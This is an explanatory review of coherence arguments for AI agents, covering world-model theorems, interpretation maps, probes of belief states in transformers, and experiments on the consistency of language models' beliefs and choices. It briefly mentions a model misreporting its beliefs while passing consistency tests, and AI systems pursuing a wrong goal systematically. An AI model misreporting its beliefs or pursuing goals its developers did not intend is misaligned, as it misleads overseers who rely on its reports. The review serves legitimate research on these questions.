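The original theorem requires the agent to see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that requirement and allows the agent to act at random. The agent's chance of success must now be more than half of the best possible chance. Otherwise it could toss a coin to decide which hand to wave, and the observer would learn nothing.

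Even an agent that can't see the state must know how the state changes. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. After choosing which hand to wave, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually take the right action in the right state often enough and nothing penalises delay. It uses its knowledge only to make the first choice. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

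The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, the agent can do as well as possible at every such goal without knowing anything about the hidden states. Recovering a world model in this case requires judging the agent's success by facts it can't see.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Learning something about an agent's beliefs from its past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on how it may act in environments where nobody has observed it. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

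A simple case shows why there has to be a limit. An agent may open one of two boxes, only one of which contains a prize. A prize in the left box would always be worth 10 to the agent, the value of a prize in the right box varies, and the observer knows both values. When a prize on the right would also be worth 10, the agent opens the left box, so it gives that box at least a 50% probability of holding the prize. When a prize on the right would be worth 20, the agent opens the right box, so its probability for the left box is at most two-thirds. If a prize on the right were worth 5, the agent would certainly open the left box. If it were worth 15, the agent would open the left box only if its probability for that box were at least 60%, and the observer can't tell from the earlier choices whether it is.

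### Training that grades outcomes

An observer could excuse an agent's circular trades by attributing to it an overwhelming preference for histories that contain them. Yudkowsky has answered Shah that training would remove such a preference, because almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes would give low scores to strategies that run in circles. He thinks natural selection has had a similar effect on animals. Katja Grace's earlier article for AI Impacts also listed selection for success among the ways coherence arguments could affect real agents.

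This assumption has considerable support in current practice. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a method that rewards a model when its result passes an automatic check for correctness.

One reply to Yudkowsky divided the case for worrying about AI into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly capable agent of this kind will do dangerous things. Training may be a good reason to accept the first claim, but that reason depends on a prediction about what developers will do, not on a theorem. The person who replied also expects powerful AI systems to care mostly about outcomes, but thinks the lack of a proof leaves an important opening for making them safe. Others objected that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments about training. Either way, the premise about training needs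 its own evidence.

Training also removes waste only if the waste affects the grade. Suppose a traveller gets a reward for being in Berkeley at the end of the day, however much money it spends. A detour through San Jose and San Francisco then doesn't lower its reward. If instead each step reduces the value of the final reward by 1%, a detour of three rides reduces it by about 3%. Training would then tend to remove the detour, but it might end before doing so.

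Developers may also want to grade more than outcomes. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers AI agents that make telephone calls for people. Such an agent should respect business hours, complete the required identity checks, and not keep calling someone who doesn't answer. Rewards for outcomes can't capture these rules, and breaking them often makes the agent look more successful. The paper therefore proposes penalising the agent for breaking rules along the way, as well as rewarding the outcome. An agent trained this way might care about its history because its developers intended it to.

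Suppose the pupils in a classroom stock market don't care how much pretend money they end up with, and trade only to make prices match their favourite numbers. Anyone who did want the money could make easy profits. A defender of coherence replied that the pupils would soon run out of money and more consistent traders would then dominate the market. That is right if the market continues for long enough and some traders want money. But the pupils lose influence because trading requires money, whereas training doesn't select against an AI system's habit unless the habit lowers the system's score.

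The same is true of beliefs, such as a belief in refunds that the training simulator never contradicts. Training has even less control over what the system expects in situations that never arise during training.

### What the assumptions do together

| Assumption | What it rules out | Why a real AI might satisfy it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated beliefs | Errors that show up in a record of forecasts | Developers train systems to predict well | Unused evidence and actions the agent never tries |
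| A limited class of utility functions | Desires made up to fit the behaviour | People build machines to improve a few simple things | False beliefs about how to get what it wants |
| Simple beliefs and utilities | Policies with no short description | No machine can store an enormous list of choices | Simple policies with no sensible purpose |
| Competence at many goals | Large errors about common events | Developers train systems to follow many instructions | What the agent wants, rare events and permanent mistakes |
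| Training that grades outcomes | Habits that lower the grade | Many developers already train systems this way | Habits that don't affect the grade, and situations outside training |

The assumptions are more useful together, because an observer has to narrow down both what the agent might believe and what it might want. But if we know that the taxi traveller wants money, knows where the taxis go and plans well, we can predict without a coherence theorem that it will stay at home.

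The theorems add more when chance is involved. Suppose an agent cares only about how much money it ends up with and knows the true odds of every gamble. The common preferences in Allais's puzzle are then inconsistent whatever utilities the agent gives to the sums, so an observer doesn't have to know how much the agent dislikes risk. If we don't assume that the agent knows the true odds, its preferences may be reasonable. It might suspect that the organiser cheats whenever one of the options is a certain $1 million, so that the advertised 90% chance of $5 million is really 50%. If it values $5 million one and a half times as much as $1 million, it should then take the certain million in the first choice and the 45% chance of $5 million in the second.

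## Can an agent's beliefs be read from its internal workings?

The taxi traveller's rides make sense if it believes in the eccentric millionaire. But whether it has that belief is a fact about the traveller, however convenient the explanation is for an observer. If the traveller has no such belief, it is wasting its money, even though the belief would explain its behaviour.

Katja Grace made this reply to Shah in her 2021 article for AI Impacts. She argues that coherence arguments constrain an agent's behaviour when combined with the beliefs and preferences it actually has. In one of her examples, a shopping assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes that justified the upgrade. An observer could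 explain these choices by saying that the assistant enjoys talking to the salesperson. But if it actually wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs the two differently each time it compares offers, then both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace also imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the argument is over. Knowing what is inside the cars therefore helps to predict what happens next, and Grace thinks the debate is about prediction. Shah showed that coherence makes no behaviour impossible, but it could still make some behaviour more likely. An agent that values a red ball inconsistently, at between ten and fifteen blue balls, is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring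 about one exact sequence of trades.

She concedes that this pressure can't be overwhelming, since people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. The pressure may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences.

### Health points

Ngo replied that neither Grace nor anyone else had explained what it means for a real system to have these internal preferences and beliefs. Grace suggests that a preference is a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour.

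Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health. But an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would fail, because the concept doesn't apply to cells and tissues. One defender of coherence arguments replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should ration care as if patients had health points, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo accepted that this might help with rationing, but he worried about people who use utilities to think about how to design an AI, which he considers more like building the liver.

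Shah replied that Grace's argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumes most of what was in dispute. They ended up with similar views. Coherence might turn an agent with weak and conflicting goals into one that pursues them consistently, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system must have goals.

### Interpretation maps

Since 2021 a small group of researchers has tried to define exactly when a system's internal states count as beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) covers systems that only receive information. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions.

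Their machine has a set of internal states. At each step it produces an output that depends only on its current state, receives an input, and moves to a new state, possibly at random. To interpret it, an observer chooses a POMDP with rewards, and an interpretation map ψ that gives each internal state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the POMDP's hidden states. The interpretation has to pass two tests:

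1. If the machine can move from m to m′ on receiving input i, then ψ(m′) must be the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the prior ψ(m), the machine's output at m and the evidence i.
2. The machine's output at m must be an optimal action for an agent with the beliefs ψ(m).

The counter that plays the tiger game as well as a Bayesian is small enough to check by hand. Its five positions are its internal states. A sound from the left adds 1 to the count, and a sound from the right subtracts 1. When the counter opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random and the count returns to 0.

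| Count | Output | Probability that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open the right door | 97% |
| 1 | Listen | 85% |
| 0 | Listen | 50% |
| −1 | Listen | 15% |
| −2 | Open the left door | 3% |

The last column is the interpretation map. Listening is 85% accurate, so if the count is 1 and the next sound comes from the left, Bayes' rule gives

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97,

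which is the probability the map assigns to a count of 2. If the sound comes from the right instead, the posterior is 50% and the count is 0, so that matches too. The other rows work in the same way. The machine also passes the second test, because listening until the count reaches 2 or −2 is the best policy at the payoffs given earlier. So an observer may say that the machine believes things about the tiger and wants the reward.

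### What the wiring leaves open

An observer who sees the counter can no longer attribute to the machine a world model in which the order of two opposite sounds matters, because the count returns to its earlier value in either order.

But the same wiring is compatible with different probabilities. Virgo and colleagues describe a similar counter whose evidence is right only 75% of the time, so a count of 2 stands for 90%, not 97%. Opening a door at that count is still optimal if the penalty for meeting the tiger is 30 instead of 100 and the agent discounts later rewards only slightly. Both interpretations pass both tests and describe the same five positions.

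Trivial interpretations also remain possible. Any machine passes if the POMDP has a single hidden state and never gives a reward, because there is then nothing to learn and, as with the uniform utility function, every action is equally good.

The combination lock example also still works, which is a more serious problem. For any deterministic machine, an observer can suppose that the world contains a hidden copy of the machine and that both receive the same coin tosses as inputs. The machine earns a reward for each step the copy runs, but the copy stops permanently if the machine ever produces an output different from its actual one. No other outputs would therefore earn as much. Under this interpretation, the machine is always certain of the copy's state, and because each input changes both in the same way, its new certainty is what Bayes' rule requires. Even a deterministic twitching robot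 passes the test this way.

Another loophole is that the first test imposes no requirements after an input to which the interpretation gives a probability of 0. An observer can therefore excuse a strange reaction by saying that the machine was sure it would never receive that input.

The tests are also too strict in one respect. Suppose a fault gives the counter a one-in-a-million chance of jumping to a random position at each step. Any count can then follow any other after either sound. Since a given prior and a given sound have only one posterior, all five counts must stand for the same belief, and the interpretation in the table fails. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every transition in a finite machine is possible, however unlikely, the machine has only interpretations in which the belief never changes. An engineer would say that the faulty counter still keeps track of the tiger nearly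 all the time, but the definition covers only exact updating, as Biehl and Virgo acknowledge.

The definition also leaves out the machine's surroundings. If someone replaced the tiger with a radio, the counter would have the same interpretation as before, but its beliefs would be false. The definition should permit this, because an account of belief has to allow for false ones. However, an observer can't use a machine's environment to choose between interpretations without adding a reason to do so. Virgo and colleagues suggest that facts such as a designer's intention or a history of natural selection might provide one.

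### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a stance, which an observer may adopt when it helps predict what the thing will do. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a mathematical version that uses only the system's behaviour. The observer attributes to the system an environment and an event that counts as success, and considers the system rational if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once.

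They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some such attribution exactly when it is deterministic. The attribution in their proof is in effect the combination lock. They regard the result as a kind of no-go theorem against telling agents from other things by watching their behavior.

One of their examples shows how an observer can infer the wrong beliefs from the actions of a perfectly rational agent. The agent needs only one success. Nine times out of ten, its first step succeeds and leads to a room where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise the first step fails and leads to a room where only action B succeeds. The rooms look the same to the agent. It should always choose B, because A succeeds only when the agent already has the one success it needs. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this choice might conclude that the agent was confident of being in the less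 likely room.

McGregor and colleagues show that one can always redescribe the goal so that only the first success counts, and that ordinary Bayesian updating then fits. Even the looser kind of updating in their theory may not fit an agent with limited memory. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always exiting fails, and so does never exiting, so the best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which works one time in four.

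McGregor and colleagues say that their theory provides no way to judge one attribution better than another. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that the limits on an agent's memory and computing power will help to exclude such explanations, but they have only begun to work on this.

### A doorstop and a detective

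In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. A device that keeps a room warm, for example, must in some sense contain a model of the room. Their proof didn't establish this for all regulators. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version for all regulators, at least in deterministic systems, by changing what it means to have a model. Under their definition, a regulator has a model if it can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities.

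The proof starts from the fact that if regulation works, there is a set of acceptable joint states of regulator and environment that lead only to states in the same set. When the regulator is in state x, we say it believes that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in that set. After any input that this belief allows, the environment's new state is paired with the regulator's new state, so the new belief is also true. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), connected interpretation maps with a related principle in control theory, but only for controllers that observe everything they control.

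The new theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the theorem assigns it one fixed belief, roughly that the door is where it should be. The theorem also assigns beliefs to a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, but these depend on what the detective has found out. People presumably have this difference in mind when they ask whether an AI system has a world model, but the theorem doesn't measure it.

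### Belief states in transformers

Experimenters can avoid part of this difficulty by building the hidden process themselves. They then know what a Bayesian should believe after any evidence, and can check whether a trained network contains those probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this with small transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024).

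Their main process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and produces a string of the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then emits a letter. Each state emits its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time. Starting from equal odds, an observer who sees an A should give the three states probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, these should change to about 36%, 59% and 5%. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) explains that predicting the next letter as well as possible requires working out these probabilities and averaging over them. The beliefs that different strings lead to form a fractal when plotted in a triangle.

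Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter. It never saw the hidden states. At each position in the string, the network holds 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which its layers read and add to. The experimenters then fitted a linear probe,

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of 64 numbers, b is the correct set of three probabilities, and W and c are chosen to make the squared error as small as possible. The probe recovered the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It also worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the correct answers among the strings, it mapped everything to the middle of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't something a probe could have produced from any set of numbers.

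A second process made it possible to check whether the network represented more than its next prediction. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start of a group of three and after a first bit of 0, but in the second case the two remaining bits must be equal. So two beliefs can agree about the next bit but differ about how the bit after it will relate to it. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-bit predictions, R² was only 0.31. The beliefs were spread over several layers, and the probe found them only when it could read all the layers at once.

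Later work has begun to explain how this pattern forms and to look for it in more realistic models. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that the network's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, builds up the pattern by moving information within the triangle of beliefs.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports an experiment in which a hidden variable with eight possible values influences ordinary-looking text. A probe on the trained model's best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The value the probe rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. A control model whose activations fitted the correct beliefs poorly could still guess the current value better than chance, so guessing the hidden value well is weaker evidence than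 matching the whole set of probabilities.

Researchers have also found belief states in a model that nobody trained for the purpose. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), the language model Qwen3.5-9B read strings from several hidden processes. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs on strings that weren't used to fit the probes, and did much better than probes fitted to random or shuffled beliefs. For every process except Mess3, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-letter probabilities did. A probe fitted to one version of a process also worked on similar versions but did badly on dissimilar ones.

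### From predicting to acting

A linear probe is in effect an interpretation map that the experimenter fits to data. Because it tolerates small errors, it avoids the problem of the faulty counter. And because the experimenter built the hidden process, they have a good reason to prefer one interpretation to the many others. These results therefore partly answer Ngo, at least about beliefs. Some networks contain quantities that behave like the probabilities of a Bayesian observer, and researchers can find them without relying on assumptions about the network's goals.

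The experiments don't include Biehl and Virgo's second test, which is whether the system acts optimally given its beliefs. The networks predict strings they can't influence and have no payoffs to weigh. Shai and colleagues note that they didn't test whether their network uses the representations to carry out Bayesian updating, so a probability that a probe can find might have little effect on what the network does.

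Suppose the taxi traveller is a neural network and we want to know whether it expects refunds. We could show it many situations in which we know how likely a refund is, train a probe to predict that probability from the network's activations, and read the probe as the traveller gets into a taxi. A low reading would be evidence that a belief in refunds doesn't justify the rides. To test whether the belief affects the traveller's choices, we could raise or lower the represented probability and see whether the traveller still gets in.

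This would be much better evidence than the rides alone, but it would concern only refunds. We couldn't fit a probe for the millionaire until we had thought of him. The poor results on dissimilar processes also suggest that a probe fitted in familiar situations may be unreliable in unfamiliar ones. Readings would be hardest to check for beliefs about actions the agent never takes, such as AIXI's expectation of hell.

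## How consistent are the beliefs and choices of current AI systems?

Few experimenters can examine the internals of the most capable language models, so most ask the models questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Inconsistent answers count against coherence only if the model had the same information each time. The traveller who rode from city to city looking for work, for example, had good reason to keep changing its plans because it learned something on every ride. Experimenters therefore have to keep what they tell the model constant, and they usually also have to assume something about its other beliefs.

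### Two prices for the same ticket

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgments often broke the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used Dutch books to measure inconsistency. They asked models to forecast events that happened after the models' training data ended, putting logically related questions in separate queries. They used ten kinds of check. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, two wordings of the same question should get the same probability, and posteriors should average to the prior.

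The score for each check is the profit that a trader could be certain of making from the model's probabilities. In one of their examples, a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 under one wording and 0.4 under another. The trader can move either price. Moving a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, so a move in the right direction makes money and a move in the wrong direction loses it. (If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat the same bet for ever and the profit would have no limit.) The trader's best plan is to move both prices to 0.555:

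| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the first price from 0.7 | −23.21 cents | +39.43 cents |
| Raise the second price from 0.4 | +32.75 cents | −29.89 cents |
| Total | +9.54 cents | +9.54 cents |

Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if a trader could make a guaranteed profit of at least one cent, which is about the profit available when a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. In December 2024 they reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 47% of the averaging checks on questions from prediction markets.

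The model learned nothing between questions, so its information was fixed, apart from anything the wording itself might suggest. These rules also hold under every world model, so a strange belief about the world can't explain a failure. Some failures may instead come from the related questions, which another language model wrote. A further query checked them, but some of the negations may still have been inexact. Other failures may be noise rather than settled contradictions, because models' answers vary at random from one query to the next.

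More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On the market questions, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities, though only 0.20 for some others. A theorem by Predd and colleagues, restated in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024), gives a mathematical reason to expect some connection. It shows that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens. For example, an agent that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain gets a total Brier penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50.

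The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total, so individual forecasts can get worse. If it does rain, for example, the agent's forecast of rain was better before the correction. This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain in accuracy when they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by giving every question a probability of 50%.

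### Can an observer predict how a model will change its mind?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the rule that posteriors average to the prior to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They checked whether the models' starting beliefs predicted how those beliefs would change as they reasoned. The models considered forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference had accepted a paper. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave the belief expressed at each step a number from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted the equation

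change in belief = M × prior belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be 0 on average. If M is 0.1 and a model starts with a belief of 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, its belief will tend to move 0.05 further upwards on the first question than on the second.

When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. However, when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 values of M differed significantly from zero.

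He and colleagues studied how the models responded to their own reasoning, without new outside evidence, so in that sense the information was fixed. But a Bayesian could still get a positive score if it was wrong about which considerations would occur to it, because its beliefs can then drift in one direction, as in Molavi's example of the signal that never came. Positive scores are therefore evidence only against a model being a Bayesian with accurate expectations about its own reasoning.

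The experiment also assumes that the judge's numbers reflect the model's beliefs. A model that opens cautiously and ends with a verdict will sound more certain at the end even if its beliefs haven't changed, and this alone would produce a positive score. Two human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they were reading the same text. He and colleagues say they are measuring only expressed beliefs. Still, on forecasting questions, the set-ups with scores further from zero also produced less accurate forecasts, which would be surprising if the scores reflected only style.

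### Ranking outcomes and lotteries

AI systems' preferences have looked more consistent than their probabilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, from a list of 500. They asked about each pair more than once and in both orders, then fitted a utility function that allowed for some randomness in the answers.

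The largest models' choices formed a cycle like the taxi traveller's in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that chose by tossing coins. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, both when the prompt stated the odds, as in a 50% chance of $100, and when the models had to judge the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

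Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models came closer to ranking the starting situations by where they were likely to lead, as a value function would. The pattern disappeared when the experimenters replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. This suggests that the models' beliefs about consequences influenced their preferences.

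What these results show about coherence depends on what the models believed in each case. A lottery question states the odds, so we know the model's probabilities if it accepts them. The election question doesn't state any odds, so whoever calculates the average needs a probability for each candidate. If the numbers don't match, the mismatch could come from either the probabilities or the utilities, just as there were two explanations of the agent looking for a prize in two rooms.

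The outcomes raise a similar difficulty because the prompt describes each option as an observation and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model's answer therefore depends on what it infers from each observation. For example, a person might dislike hearing an ambulance outside because it suggests that someone is hurt, even if they have nothing against ambulances.

Another objection is that pooling the two orders hides some inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option reverses its preference whenever the order changes, but its pooled answers split 50/50, which the method treats as indifference. Pooling is a sensible way to find any preference that remains after removing the effect of order, but the low rate of cycles then describes only the pooled answers, not the individual ones.

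The choices were also hypothetical. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing behaviour when they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the fitted utilities leave many of the answers unexplained.

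### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model could have perfectly consistent probabilities and still ignore them when it acts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) tested for this in GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In each of four diagnostic tasks, a model read a description of a patient and gave the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, so that neither answer could influence the other, it read the same description and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

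The experimenters didn't have to know what the models wanted, but they had to assume that a model's utility depends only on its decision and the patient's true condition, not on the description the model was shown. They point out that without this assumption, any behaviour would fit some utility function, as in Shah's recipe.

One test is whether the stated probability reflects all the information about the patient's condition that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model gives each patient in a large group a 30% probability of being ill but diagnoses only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's decisions use information that the 30% leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though most of the failures were small. Using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict who was ill reduced the error by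 an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the other models.

The other test is whether a model's decisions shift towards those that suit an ill patient as its stated probability of illness rises. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama 4 Scout clearly failed on children with fever. Yamin and colleagues caution that passing both tests doesn't prove that a model holds the belief it reports, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

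They also checked whether each model's overall probability matched the weighted average of the probabilities it gave for each possible value of a further fact about the patient. The errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. The models that acted most consistently on their probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this test, so a model can have one kind of coherence without the other.

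*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) tested more directly whether models act on their stated confidence. It let them abstain from hard academic questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, a model facing a penalty of 1 should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, but a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. But the models abstained about equally often at every penalty. Their stated confidence was informative enough that a simple rule based on it would have avoided large losses.

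The questions and the penalties were both fixed, which leaves few ways to defend the models' choices as consistent. The models may have been almost certain of their answers, whatever confidence they reported. Or they may have had no preference for more points, which is quite plausible because nothing else depended on the points.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026) described an experiment in which models answered a question, reported their confidence, and then chose whether to pass the answer on to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Reported confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. This is compatible with the January result, because a model can hold back the answers it is least sure of without holding back more of them when mistakes have worse consequences.

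### One belief behind sixteen answers

The broadest of these tests is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), which studied nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they sent 16 separate prompts containing the same information. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it.

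Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could account for all the answers. With no limit on how the number relates to the answers, one number could encode any behaviour, so they required that a higher degree of belief always make the corresponding action more likely.

With that restriction, the idea worked well for the most capable models. The experimenters could infer the number from a model's decisions and use it to predict the probabilities the model would state, or infer it from stated probabilities and predict the decisions. These predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers did together. Weaker models were much less predictable.

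Some of the prompts presented the same decision in three ways:

- Act if the probability is above one third.
- Treat a missed case as twice as costly as a false alarm.
- Take a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

At probability p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. A model that maximises expected points should therefore make the same decision under all three prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to using the right threshold under every wording. Weaker models used different thresholds for different wordings, and often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since it could reflect a dislike of risk. That explanation would make the model's utility depend on whether the prompt mentions a bet, so the observer would again be dividing outcomes more finely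 in order to describe the model as coherent.

These results are much better than o1-mini's in 2024, but the tests were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved. The results also cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are very different from an agent's work on a project that takes days.

Smolin and Wilder also looked at whether a belief belongs to a model or to a single run of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the rounds. For a machine with limited computing power, reasoning can have much the same effect as evidence, as with the digits of π. Two runs given the same prompt may therefore reason differently and disagree without either being inconsistent.

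### Repeating the question

Inconsistent answers are harder to excuse when a question has a clear answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could justify a change of answer. The frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task to study a particular fault often did, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves. This complicates the argument that training removes incoherence, because some extra training seems to have introduced it.

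Random variation is also the subject of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task and divided the error into two parts:

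error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability p and otherwise always chooses the same wrong option. Its total squared error is 2(1 − p), of which 2p(1 − p) is variance, so its error-incoherence is p. Error-incoherence is therefore 0% for a model that is always wrong and 90% for one that is right nine times in ten.

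Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and with the number of actions they took on programming tasks. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again.

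The tasks stayed the same between attempts, but on two of the benchmarks the experimenters changed the worked examples in the prompt. Some of the variation there may be due to the different prompts.

Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity switch between that definition and the ordinary meaning. Replying to the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The author added that they hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three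 distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

Error-incoherence is not the measure that coherence arguments need. A taxi traveller who rides the same circle every day is the standard example of an incoherent agent, yet has an error-incoherence of 0 because their behaviour has no variance. An agent with a poor memory may have high error-incoherence because acting at random is sometimes its best strategy.

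People have used coherence arguments to predict that advanced AI will pursue its goals consistently, and the paper bears on that prediction. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. But they tested mostly tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the models had been trained on roughly the right objective. If the training objective is wrong, they expect systematic error to dominate as models become more capable.
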